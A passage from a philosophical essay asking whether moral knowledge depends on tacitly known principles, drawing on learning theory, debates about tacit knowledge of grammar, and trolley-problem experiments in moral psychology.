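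Thagard agreed that one part of transduction, using information about which new cases have come up, was new, but he knew of no experimental evidence that people learn concepts that way. He thought the other part, going from case to case without a rule, was familiar. John Stuart Mill had described it in the nineteenth century, and psychologists had studied reasoning by analogy and proposed that people store concepts as collections of remembered instances. Thagard added that neural networks, on the standard interpretation, encode statistical patterns rather than rules.

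Harman and Kulkarni replied that it was unclear whether these examples do without rules. Once a network of the usual kind has stopped learning, it always gives the same output for the same input, so it defines a rule. So does a person who classifies each new case the same way as the most similar case she remembers. This is correct if a rule is any function from cases to verdicts, but moral principles also have to explain why acts are right or wrong. The fact that an act most resembles something a person's mother once called wrong explains at most why that person believes it is wrong.

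Thagard also objected that people make inferences to understand things as well as to reach reliable conclusions. Someone who has seen many drunks may recognise another by his stagger, but to explain the stagger she needs a generalization about what alcohol does to the body. Harman and Kulkarni answered that a learner's bias can favour rules that provide understanding, and that they had never meant statistical learning theory to cover all inductive reasoning. Thagard's point does not undermine Harman's conclusion about justified verdicts, but it suggests that a person who reasoned only from case to case might often know that an act was wrong without being able to explain why.

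### Is an inductive bias a moral principle?

If every learner needs a bias, generalists may say that the bias is the principle they were looking for. If the child's assumption that deaths count the same way in every case were false, her verdict on the new act would be right only by luck. Her bias also seems to have moral content, because she pays attention to promises and lives and ignores the colour of the van. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a view on which a bias is literally a belief. For a subjective Bayesian, the probabilities a learner starts with are her degrees of belief, and she revises them in light of the examples.

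Particularists can reply that the same assumption, that each feature always counts in the same direction, would help her learn which bowls of oatmeal are tasty. It does not mention promises, deaths or wrongness, and it does not explain why any act is wrong. A learner also does not have to believe it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that most people who use Bayesian methods choose their starting probabilities partly for convenience, and a child's bias may just result from how her brain works, much as a trained network's bias depends partly on how its designers built it. If she had to know that her bias was correct before she could learn anything, she would need earlier learning to support it, and that learning would need a bias of its own.

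The particularist seems right that the child's bias, the assumption that features count in a constant direction, is not itself a moral principle. But generalists do not need it to be one. Together with her parents' five verdicts, the assumption implies that broken promises and deaths count against an act and that saving a life counts in its favour, and these are contributory principles. If she draws these conclusions and relies on them to judge the next act, her verdict depends on moral principles.

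A child who goes by similarity to remembered cases need not draw any such conclusions. Her judgments depend on which cases she finds similar. If she treats two acts as alike because both cost lives, and ignores the colour of the van, a generalist can say that her sense of similarity already contains a view about what matters morally. The particularist's best answer is that her sense of similarity need not contain such a view at the start. Harman and Kulkarni report that certain methods which judge a case by its nearest neighbours eventually come as close as one likes to the best possible rule, whatever the underlying probabilities. Even a learner with a crude sense of similarity could therefore become a good judge of the kinds of cases she meets, given enough correctly labelled examples. But there is no general limit on how many she would need, and real children seem to manage with few.

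## When it is correct to say that someone tacitly knows a principle

A child may learn from her parents' verdicts that breaking a promise counts against an act, without ever putting this into words. Generalists will say she tacitly knows a moral principle, while particularists will say she has become sensitive to promises. To decide between them, we need to know what tacit knowledge requires.

The choice of a standard for knowing a principle can by itself settle whether epistemic generalism is true. If a person knows a principle whenever her verdicts fit it, then everyone who judges consistently knows one, because some general statement fits any consistent set of verdicts. Epistemic generalism is then trivially true. If she knows a principle only when she can state it, epistemic generalism is plainly false, because people often know that an act is wrong but cannot state a principle that makes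 it wrong.

A person's behavior can fit a rule she doesn't know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations describe her movements, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance. Since the 1960s, philosophers and linguists have argued about what else it takes for a speaker to know the grammar of her language. Most of the criteria they proposed can be adapted to moral judgment.

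### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined Danish boys learning English at two schools. One school uses an old-fashioned grammar that draws on the Latin grammarians, and the other a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit their speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Quine thought a rule guides someone only if she knows it and can state it, so neither grammar guides native speakers of English, although both fit what they say.

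The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers thought that native speakers have a particular set of rules in mind without being able to state it. If so, one grammar can be right and another wrong even when both fit the sentences speakers accept equally well. Quine accepted that speakers have some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, since they can produce endlessly many. He doubted that they unconsciously prefer one of two equivalent systems of rules. For the claim that they do to mean anything, he argued, the preference must affect something speakers are disposed to do besides accept certain sentences. It might affect which inferences they are willing to draw, for example.

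Quine thought that asking speakers would not help. Suppose a sentence has three parts, and one grammar groups the first two together while another groups the last two. If we don't know what would make one grouping the real one, we don't understand our question, so we can't learn much from a speaker's answer. Most philosophers think Chomsky answered Quine's criticisms, though King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues he did not. The same difficulty arises if we ask a wise person which principle guides her. She may choose one that fits her verdicts, but we still need to know what would make it the one that guides her, rather than another that fits them equally well.

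According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel compared tacit knowledge of grammar to a feeling that a patient in psychoanalysis has denied. The patient may eventually acknowledge the feeling and recognise it "from the inside" instead of inferring it from his behaviour. Nagel thought that speakers often recognise an accurately stated rule of grammar in this way, and that we can credit them with knowing a rule if such recognition is possible in principle. The philosopher Stephen Stich doubted that speakers could recognise most of the rules linguists propose, because those rules are so abstract and technical.

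Moral principles do better than grammatical rules on Nagel's test. "Causing pain counts against an act" contains no technical terms, and most people would agree with it immediately. But people also agree with false statements, which they could not have known, as many adults did with "All lions have manes" in the experiments on generics. A person may also agree with a moral principle because she quickly thinks of a few cases that fit it, and her agreement is then no evidence that the principle guided her earlier verdicts.

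### A hundred sentences and twenty words

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a criterion that does not depend on what speakers can recognise. Crispin Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains it with Evans's example of a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

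One could describe what a speaker of this language knows by listing the meaning of each of the hundred sentences. Or one could give the meanings of the twenty words and add a rule of combination, that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the person named. The second description has only 21 items but gives every sentence the same meaning as the list does.

On Evans's view, a speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory if she has twenty states, one for each word, that cause her to understand sentences as she does. Two of these states help explain how she understands any given sentence, and each state helps explain how she understands ten sentences. A speaker who had only memorised the list would have a hundred separate states. The two speakers would agree about every sentence, but we could tell them apart by how they learn and forget.

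Suppose a learner hears the ten sentences about John and the ten about baldness, which makes nineteen because "John is bald" is in both groups. If she has learned the words, she can now understand the other 81 sentences. If she has memorised whole sentences, she still has to learn each of those 81 separately. The two kinds of speaker would also differ if an injury or illness affected their memories. Someone who forgets what "a" means stops understanding ten sentences, while someone who loses an entry from the list stops understanding only one.

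Martin Davies showed that patterns of loss can be misleading. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his example of a speaker who has memorised all hundred sentences, which her brain stores in a ten-by-ten grid. Two kinds of nutrient keep the memory cells working. We can imagine that one kind flows along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to one row failed, she would forget all ten sentences about John, just like someone who had forgotten the name. But the only connection between those ten entries is their shared supply.

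Davies therefore also considered how speakers revise what they know. If a speaker who knows the words learns that "a" names James and not John, she will understand all ten sentences containing "a" differently. The speaker with the grid will change only the entries that someone corrects. Revision can also distinguish between two theories that both work word by word. A third theory has no general rule for combining words and instead builds the combination into each of the ten predicates. Suppose a speaker discovers that "Fa" means that John *used to be* bald. If her mistake was about how words combine in general, she may correct all her sentences together. On the third theory, she would have to correct each predicate separately.

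| | A list of sentences | Words and a rule of combination | Words, with the rule built into each predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items the speaker knows | 100 | 21 | 20 |
| Sentences she loses if she forgets one name | does not apply | 10 | 10 |
| Sentences that change when she corrects one item about how words combine | 1 | 100 | 10 |

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the worry that someone could invent another version of the nutrient story in which revisions also spread for reasons unrelated to meaning. Davies would then have to explain what makes a state carry information rather than just cause things to happen in a suitable pattern.

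### A hundred verdicts on broken promises

A moral version of Evans's language could have ten promises and ten excuses for breaking them, which makes a hundred cases. Anna might have a separate verdict on each case. Or she might have a sense of how important each promise is and how good each excuse is, and think that someone may break a promise if the excuse outweighs it. That again makes 21 items, one for each promise, one for each excuse, and one for the principle that combines them.

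Suppose the promises range in importance from 1 to 10. Going to a friend's recital has an importance of 3, and helping a neighbour move a sofa has 4. Anna rates the strength of an invitation to a better party as an excuse at 4.5, and that of a mild headache at 4. She therefore thinks it is fine to miss the recital for either reason, and fine to let the neighbour down for the party. Then she sees how hurt her friend is, and decides that missing the recital for the party was wrong.

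If she has a hundred separate verdicts, she can change this one and leave the rest alone. If she has the 21 items, she has to change something that also affects other cases. She might lower the strength of a better party as an excuse to 2.5, but then it no longer excuses her from moving the sofa either. Or she might raise the importance of the recital to 5, but then a headache no longer excuses missing it. We could find out which change she had made by asking her about the sofa and the headache.

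The verdict on the sofa is especially informative because moving a sofa is so unlike going to a recital. A person who judges by similarity to remembered cases will also change several verdicts when she corrects one. If Anna judges this way and now remembers the recital as something she should not have missed, she may also condemn missing a school play. But she has no reason to change her verdict on the sofa unless she finds the two cases alike because both involve leaving someone for a party. The evidence that she grasps something like a principle is stronger when the acts whose verdicts change together are more varied, and when they share more exactly the feature that the principle mentions.

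Verdicts can also change together for irrelevant reasons. After a bad night, Anna might be harsher about every broken promise. To rule this out, we could give her a specific reason and see which verdicts change. If she learns that breaking a promise matters because people rely on promises, she should become stricter about promises that people relied on, but not about those that everyone had forgotten. Timing also matters, because if she spends an evening thinking about the recital, works out a principle and applies it to everything else, she knows the principle now but may not have known it before.

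Holists will doubt that anyone's verdicts divide up so neatly. A fever is usually an excuse for missing an appointment, but it is a reason to keep one with a doctor. If Anna came to take fevers more seriously, she might become more lenient towards people who miss recitals and stricter with people who miss medical appointments. Giving fever the same strength as an excuse in every case would not explain both changes. But a single state, perhaps a concern for what sick people need, could explain both, and a generalist could try to state a principle about that.

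Loss would be harder to study, because it would take an injury that affected some moral judgments and spared others. In *Reviving Rawls' linguistic analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman investigate whether people have a "moral grammar", and ask whether some brain damage disrupts moral competence but leaves other reasoning intact. Such damage would suggest that moral judgment has causes of its own. But it would show that a person had tacitly known a principle about promises only if it affected her verdicts on promises and left most of her other moral verdicts unchanged. A reply to their paper, *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, argues that the comparison with language can guide research even if it is weak.

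### Whether a tacit principle is a belief

Evans did not think that tacit knowledge of this kind was belief. Crispin Wright illustrates why with a rat that avoids a food which once made it ill. The rat's disposition is not a belief that the food is poisonous, because all the rat does is avoid the food. A person who believed this could also keep the food away from her family, take small doses to build up resistance, or give it to an enemy, depending on what else she believed and wanted. A speaker's tacit knowledge of what "a" means is more like the rat's disposition, since she uses it only to understand sentences that contain "a".

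Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives two marks of belief. People can normally become conscious of what they believe, and they can combine almost any belief with others to reach new conclusions. He calls states that help to produce beliefs but lack these marks "subdoxastic". Suppose a speaker's language system stores a rule of grammar, and she comes to believe that if this rule is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule is cut off from her ordinary reasoning. A linguist who consciously believed the rule would probably draw that conclusion.

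We can test moral principles in the same way. Suppose Anna never blames anyone for breaking a promise made under threat, and a historian tells her that if such promises do not bind, a certain peace treaty was void. If she already believes that they do not bind, she can infer that the treaty was void. If she has only a sensitivity to threats, she may have to think of some cases first. She would probably reach the conclusion fairly easily, whereas few speakers could do anything similar with a rule of syntax. She also has the concepts of a promise and a threat, while most speakers lack the technical concepts that linguists use to state grammatical rules. Many moral principles are therefore better candidates for belief than the rules of grammar.

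But asking people about a principle may give them a belief they didn't have before. Stich describes an experiment by the psychologist E. H. Hess, who showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman. In one, he had enlarged her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that photograph but couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the difference if Hess had drawn their attention to her pupils. Stich thinks they would then have formed a new belief, not remembered an old one. Anna might likewise form her belief about threats only when she hears about the treaty.

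A state may not have to be a belief to serve as a premise. Gilbert Harman thought that perception involves inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina, and that only beliefs can take part in inference. He concluded that the stimulations are beliefs. Stich agreed that inference may go back that far, but thought it better to say that states other than beliefs can take part in it. If Stich is right, the implicit inferences that Väyrynen finds behind moral perception could use a tacit principle that the perceiver does not believe.

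### What a wise person would have to grasp

McKeever and Ridge claim in their book that a wise person could articulate every consideration that might matter. If so, her knowledge of these considerations would consist of ordinary beliefs. Their later claim that she needs only an implicit grasp of principles is much more plausible, and Evans's criterion helps specify what such a grasp would be. By that criterion, she would implicitly grasp a principle about promises if a single state explained her verdicts about promises and she revised those verdicts together for relevant reasons.

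Evidence of this kind can more easily support the claim that she grasps a few principles than the claim that she grasps a complete set. Researchers could test whether she grasps a principle about promises without knowing anything about the rest of morality. But even if every item on McKeever and Ridge's checklist passed the test, there might be further exceptions that nobody had thought to test. So the criterion suits hedged and contributory principles better than exceptionless ones.

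Horgan and Timmons, in *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, make a similar claim about ordinary people. They argue against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who thinks that people mostly reach moral judgments by gut feeling and invent reasons afterwards. They think the standing structure of a typical person's mind embodies the information in moral principles, which could be true even if she never represents a principle to herself. This claim needs a criterion as much as McKeever and Ridge's does. Without one, any mind that reliably produced the right verdicts might count as embodying the principles that fit them.

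### One cause and several principles

Particularists can accept that a single state lies behind many of a person's verdicts but deny that this state is knowledge of a principle. A wine taster with a cold misjudges every red wine because her verdicts all depend on her sense of smell, which is not knowledge of a principle about red wines. Similarly, Anna's verdicts on cruelty might all depend on how much the sight of pain upsets her.

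Crispin Wright makes a similar objection to Evans. Suppose we discover that one brain state helps explain how a speaker understands all ten sentences about John. We would not have to say that the state has the content "'a' names John", because we could list what the hundred sentences mean and add that these ten have a common cause. Alexander Miller, who defends Evans's approach, replies that a theory that has to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever terms we state it in.

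Davies's requirement answers the simplest versions of the particularist's objection. The taster's nose does not change when she learns something about wine. But if Anna becomes stricter about exactly those promises that people relied on, because she has learned that reliance matters, we would naturally describe the change in terms of promises and reliance. A particularist can still call it a trained sensitivity, but the dispute is then more about whether to describe it as a grasp of a contributory principle than about what is going on in Anna's mind.

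Particularists may like another feature of Evans's account. The theory of the tiny language has 21 items, but Evans credits the speaker with only 20 states, none of which corresponds to the rule of combination. Wright considers this a defect, because without the rule the meanings of the words do not determine the meaning of any sentence. In the moral case, the rule of combination is the rule for weighing promises against excuses. If Evans's account were correct, Anna might grasp how much promises and excuses each count without separately grasping how to weigh them against each other. This would suit Ross's view of how people weigh duties.

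Wright himself compares a theory of meaning to a theory of how homing pigeons find their way. Someone could write a computer program that used what a pigeon can sense to work out where it should fly. Scientists could then investigate whether pigeons embody such a program, without supposing that a pigeon knows anything about navigation. Wright adds that the pigeon's brain need not have a separate state for each instruction in the program. If the same is true of people, someone could embody the information in a moral principle even though no single state corresponded to it, so failing Evans's test would not prove that she lacked the principle. But without the demand for separate states, we need some other way to distinguish embodying a principle from merely fitting it.

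Particularists can also use Quine's point about equivalent grammars. Anna's verdicts might fit the principle that breaking a promise is wrong unless there is a good enough excuse. If everyone she knows relies on the promises they receive, her verdicts might fit equally well the principle that it is wrong to let down people who rely on you. A case in which nobody relied on the promise would separate these principles, but other pairs are harder to separate. Two principles might assign the same moral status to every possible act and differ only in how they explain it. For instance, on one principle breaking a promise might be wrong because it shows disrespect, while on the other it might show disrespect because it is wrong.

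Revision might help here as well, since a person who gave up one explanation might also change her mind about other things. But if she would respond to every case and argument in the same way whichever principle she grasped, it is hard to see what would make it true that she grasped one and not the other. Generalists may say that this hardly matters if she grasps what the two have in common. But it does matter if a moral principle is defined as something that explains why acts are right or wrong. If at most one of the two explanations is true, and nothing about Anna settles which she accepts, we cannot credit her with knowing the true one.

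### Justifying a verdict or only causing it

Even if Anna's verdicts pass every test and a single state explains why she condemns people who break promises, that state may not justify her in condemning them. Hunger, for example, may explain a judge's severity without justifying it.

In a blog post that shares its title with Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Smithies argues that subdoxastic states cannot justify anything. He points out that beliefs have to meet standards of rationality. It is irrational, for example, to believe something and also believe its opposite. But a person can sincerely believe a mistaken theory of grammar while her language system stores the correct rule, and she is not irrational. Smithies holds that an unconscious representation can justify a belief only if it needs justification itself, and subdoxastic states do not.

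Smithies disagrees with Stich about what makes a state a belief. He thinks conscious access is what matters, and that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when one considers whether it is. Suppose someone is disposed to judge that a certain rule of grammar is correct, and believes that if it is correct then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies thinks this would be irrational, and that its irrationality shows she believes the rule even though it is cut off from her other beliefs.

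A person can meet this standard without being able to come up with the principle on her own. If Anna would judge, as soon as she considered the matter, that breaking a promise counts against an act, she may have believed it all along, and the belief might justify some of her verdicts. Few people would so readily accept a long exceptionless principle that states all its conditions. On Smithies's view, then, simple contributory principles are more likely to justify verdicts than the principles that McKeever and Ridge attribute to the wise.

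But the belief justifies her verdict on the driver only if the verdict is also based on it. If a friend persuaded Anna that promises never matter and she still condemned everyone who broke one, that would suggest her verdicts had never depended on the belief.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further than Smithies and denies that what Evans calls tacit knowledge is knowledge at all, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts. Even if that is right, a fluent speaker still knows that "The children was late" is a mistake. If the rule stored in her language system does not justify her belief, something else must. A particularist can likewise accept that tacit principles cause many moral verdicts without accepting that moral knowledge depends on those principles for its justification.

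A person might rely on her own track record. In a discussion below his post, Smithies considers patients with blindsight, who have no conscious vision in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. A patient may notice that he is inclined to guess that there is an X, know that his guesses are usually right, and conclude that there probably is one. Smithies thinks that the patient's unconscious perception then does nothing to justify his conclusion. Anna could reason similarly from her inclination to condemn an act. But she would first have to find out that her inclinations are usually right, and she could hardly do that without some other source of moral knowledge, such as people she trusts.

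Generalists can instead reject Smithies's view and say that a reliable process is enough to justify a verdict, whether or not the person has access to it. Harman's defence of transduction began with a similar premise. A tacit principle could then help justify Anna's verdicts by making them reliable. But by the same standard, a person who reliably judged new acts by their similarity to remembered ones would be justified too, even if she grasped no principle. To defend epistemic generalism this way, generalists would have to show that nobody could judge reliably without tacit principles, not just that some people's verdicts depend on them.

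## Experiments on people who judge by rules they cannot state

Psychologists have tried to find out whether a single tacit rule explains many of a person's moral verdicts. They usually change one feature of a story at a time to see how the verdicts shift. Many of their stories come from the trolley problem, a set of cases that grew out of a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway train will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to throw a large man off a bridge into the train's path. Most people think it is permissible to divert the train but not to throw the man off the bridge. Both acts would kill one person and save five, and few people can say why they judge them differently.

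### Mikhail's moral grammar

In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), Mikhail, a legal scholar, attributes these verdicts to an unconscious and innate "moral grammar". He compares it to the knowledge that enables native speakers to recognise grammatical sentences, a comparison John Rawls had suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). On Mikhail's hypothesis, someone who hears about an act unconsciously does roughly the following:

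1. She puts the events in order of time.
2. She works out which events cause which.
3. She picks out the good and bad effects, including any battery, which roughly means harmful contact that the victim has not agreed to.
4. She identifies the agent's end and sorts the other events into means and side effects.
5. She applies moral rules to the result.

For the two trolley cases, the fourth step gives this analysis:

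| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| End | The train does not kill the five. | The train does not kill the five. |
| Means | The bystander throws the switch and turns the train. | Someone grabs the man, throws him and so makes the train hit him. Each of these is a battery. |
| Side effects | The train hits the man on the side track (a battery) and kills him. | The man dies. |

One of the rules forbids intentional battery, and another is the principle of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, this principle sometimes permits causing harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In the switch case the only battery is a side effect, so the principle can permit it. In the footbridge case all three batteries are means, so the ban applies.

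The man's death is a side effect even in the footbridge case. His body has to stop the train, but the plan would work just as well if he survived. A rule against killing people as a means would therefore not clearly prohibit throwing him, but a rule against battery does.

In *Any Animal Whatever* (2013), Mikhail takes his account of battery from American law. A harmful battery consists of an act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, and resulting harmful contact. Consent and other justifications are considered afterwards, as defences. If people's minds work this way, the ban on battery is a hedged principle, and they use their tacit knowledge of defences to judge when the hedge applies.

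Mikhail's hypothesis would suit generalists, because a few rules would yield verdicts on endlessly many acts. Hauser, Young and Cushman argue in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* that people could not store a separate verdict for every act, since actions combine into new events as freely as words combine into new sentences. This is a good reason to think that verdicts depend on parts that people can recombine, but it does not show that those parts are means, ends and batteries.

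Mikhail and two colleagues first tested the pair of cases on 40 people in the 1990s and found a large difference between the answers to the two. Some participants were puzzled by their own answers. One wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario."

### Denise, Frank, Ned and Oscar

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put similar cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website. They came from 120 countries, but most were from English-speaking ones. Each person read several stories, but the researchers compared only their verdicts on the first, so that earlier stories could not influence the result. In one story, Denise, a passenger on a train, can turn it onto a side track, and 89% said she may. In another, Frank can shove a man off a footbridge, and 11% said he may.

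These figures fit the principle of double effect, but they also fit other rules. Unlike Denise, Frank has to touch his victim, and he creates a new threat rather than redirecting an existing one. So the researchers wrote a second pair of stories, in which Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that diverts the train for a while onto a side track. In Ned's case, a heavy man is standing there, and his body will slow the train enough for the five to escape. In Oscar's case, a heavy object will slow the train, but a man is standing in front of it. Diverting the train will kill the man on the side track in both cases, but only Ned needs the train to hit the man. Of the people asked, 56% judged Ned's act permissible and 72% judged Oscar's permissible.

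This is better evidence that the distinction between means and side effects influences verdicts, but the effect is modest. Going by these percentages, at least 16% of people would excuse Oscar and condemn Ned. The share could be higher if some people would do the reverse, but it cannot be more than 44%, because the other 56% excuse Ned. So most people either do not draw the distinction here or do not give it enough weight to change their verdict from permissible to impermissible.

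When people judged both cases in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues think the stories were so alike that people felt they should give the same answer. They may be right, but we would not expect this from a rule of grammar, because the mistake in "The children was late" is easier to notice next to "The children were late".

*The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* (Mahlmann 2023) defends the hypothesis of a moral grammar and distinguishes people's capacity for moral judgment from the verdicts they give. Interests and passions can distort those verdicts, much as alcohol blurs vision without changing how the visual system is built. A wish to appear consistent could distort them too. The distinction is reasonable, but its defenders need an independent way to tell which verdicts are distorted. Otherwise they could explain away any verdict that did not fit the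 grammar.

The researchers also asked people who had judged the two stories in a pair differently to explain why. They accepted any answer that gave a real difference between the stories as the reason. Even by this generous standard, only 30% of the answers they counted for Denise and Frank were good enough. People who had read some moral philosophy did better, at 41%.

Since so few people had judged Ned and Oscar differently in one session, the researchers wrote to people who had judged only one of them, on average 20 weeks earlier, and asked about the other. Across the two sessions, 68 people excused Oscar and condemned Ned. Only three of the 23 explanations the researchers counted from this group were sufficient. With so few explanations, they estimated that the true share of sufficient ones could be anywhere between 2% and 34%.

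They excluded explanations that were blank or added an assumption to the story, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. This removed 267 of 597 explanations for Denise and Frank, and 45 of 68 for Ned and Oscar. If some of these people did make such assumptions when they judged, their verdicts may have had nothing to do with double effect.

### Three principles and the people who use them

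Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used more varied stories to test three principles:

- The action principle: harm that someone causes by acting is worse than equal harm that results from failing to act.
- The intention principle: harm that someone intends as a means is worse than equal harm that is only a foreseen side effect.
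- The contact principle: harm is worse if the agent causes it by physical contact with the victim.

Their 332 participants rated acts and omissions on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each principle, and the two stories in a pair differed only in the feature the principle concerns. Participants then explained some of the ratings that fitted a principle, giving 526 usable explanations. The percentages below are shares of these explanations, not of people, because one person could explain up to five pairs.

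| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Smallest and largest average difference in rating | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.10 to 1.07 |
| Explanations that could account for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Explanations that expressed uncertainty | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Explanations that denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |

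People could usually state the action principle but seldom the intention principle. Someone who can state a principle afterwards may not have used it, since she may have worked it out when the researchers asked her to explain. Failing to state a principle is better evidence that she did not consciously reason from it, because she should normally remember doing so a few minutes earlier. So this study is strong evidence against the view that people always reach verdicts by conscious reasoning from principles.

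The study by Cushman and colleagues is weaker evidence for tacit rules, because they define a principle as a single factor that consistently affects people's judgments and say they assume nothing about the psychological mechanism. The participants' ratings therefore show that average verdicts fit three generalizations, but not what produces those verdicts.

None of the 18 averages went in the opposite direction, even though the stories involved speedboats, fires, sharks and chemicals, whereas a holist might expect a feature to make some acts worse and others better. But the size of the difference varied a great deal between stories, which does not suggest that each feature has a fixed weight. All the stories were also about deadly harm, and nobody tested a case in which a holist would expect a reversal, such as contact that comforts a dying person.

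Averages can also hide differences between people. In most pairs of stories, individual ratings varied much more than the average difference between the two stories, so some participants probably treated the two alike or preferred the one the principle condemns. To show that a single state underlies one person's verdicts, researchers would have to test whether the people who care most about intention in the speedboat story also care most about it in the fire. Better still, they could persuade someone that it does not matter whether a harm is a means, and see whether her verdicts on all these stories changed together. That would come close to the tests Evans and Davies proposed for tacit knowledge of a language.

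### Does a moral rule produce the pattern?

Cushman and Young (2011) looked for a common cause and found one that was not specific to morality. They report that the distinctions between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, also affect how people represent events in non-moral terms. They give evidence that the distinctions influence moral verdicts through these representations. For example, people might see Ned as having hit the man on purpose, and Oscar as having done so less deliberately. Someone with no rule about means and side effects could then judge Ned more harshly simply because she thinks it worse to harm people on purpose.

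This is good evidence that one state affects many verdicts, but it makes it less likely that the state contains the principle of double effect. It counts less against a modest generalism. If people apply "harming someone on purpose counts against an act" to whatever they see as done on purpose, they may still tacitly grasp a contributory principle, one simpler than Mikhail's.

The psychologist Joshua Greene has a different explanation, which he calls a dual-process theory. When people imagine harming someone in a close, personal way, they react emotionally against it. When the harm is impersonal, they are more likely to reason about costs and benefits. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered 25 personal dilemmas, including the footbridge, and 19 impersonal ones. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. Sinhababu (2013)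 cites a later experiment by Greene's group in which a second mental task interfered selectively with utilitarian judgments, as one would expect if those judgments take more effort.

Mikhail objects that the two sets of dilemmas differ in much more than how personal they are. By his count, 22 of the 25 personal dilemmas describe intentional battery or murder, two describe rape or sexual battery, and one describes a negligent failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas involve battery, and only one of those batteries is purposeful. The rest include tax evasion, insider trading and vaccine policy. People unsurprisingly react more emotionally to murder than to tax evasion. Mikhail thinks people first unconsciously classify an act as a battery or a murder, and that the emotion follows.

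His count shows that the brain scans cannot settle whether emotion produces the verdicts, but it does not show that the classification comes first. The case of Ned and Oscar is a more direct problem for Greene. Each of them throws a switch, so the difference between personal and impersonal harm cannot explain why people judge Ned more harshly. However, the verdicts on Ned and Oscar differed by 16 percentage points, compared with 78 for Denise and Frank. An emotional reaction to pushing someone could account for much of the extra gap between Denise and Frank. The two sides have since moved closer together. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) look for a view on which several systems contribute to moral judgment.

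If Greene is right about the footbridge case, one emotional reaction explains people's verdicts on many kinds of personal harm. Whether having that reaction amounts to grasping a principle depends on how it responds to reasons. A surgeon learns not to recoil from cutting people open, and she may also change her mind about which cuts are wrong. If her revulsion simply fades with practice, it is less like moral knowledge than like a cold that dulls a wine taster's palate.

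### Verdicts that survive the loss of their reasons

Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many said this was wrong because it might produce an unhealthy baby or upset the siblings. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out these harms, they often admitted they had no reason left but still said it was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding and uses it to support his view that people mostly find their reasons after they have judged. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe his work as part of a forceful challenge to the older assumption that ordinary people judge by principles they can put into words.

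Cushman and colleagues point out that a simple ban on sex between siblings may be enough to account for these verdicts, although particularists may welcome a verdict that people keep without any reason behind it. Any of Haidt's participants could have stated the ban, but they could not justify it. Someone who thinks that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions might find it just as hard to say why. Ross, who took basic moral principles to be self-evident, would not have expected people to find a further reason for them.

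A person who keeps her verdict may also have a reason that the story does not remove. She might doubt that the siblings could be sure of coming to no harm, or think it wrong to take such a risk even if all goes well. Dumbfounding is therefore good evidence that people's stated reasons are often not what sustains their verdicts, but it provides little evidence about whether a tacit principle sustains them.

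Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) used hypnosis to prime people to feel disgust. These people judged acts more severely, and some made up reasons for their judgments. Here too, a single state affected several verdicts, but the disgust was unrelated to what was wrong with any of the acts.

### Are moral rules taught?

The comparison between morality and grammar is weakest on learning. Young children learn that one can say "Frank's foolish" but not "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", although nobody teaches them this. Linguists who follow Chomsky infer that children must be born with some of the principles of grammar. But parents constantly tell children not to hit, take or lie, and often explain why, so children hardly need an innate rule against battery to learn not to hit people.

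The objection is less convincing for the principle of double effect, which few parents have heard of. Catholic theologians developed it, so if people learned it mainly through teaching, Catholics should use it more than others. In Hauser and colleagues' study, 56% of Catholics excused Ned and 75% excused Oscar. The figures for people with no religion were 53% and 72%, so the gap was 19 points in both groups. Studying moral philosophy may still strengthen the distinction, since the gap was 25 points among people who had studied some and 13 among those who had not. But people who already draw such distinctions may also be more likely to study philosophy.

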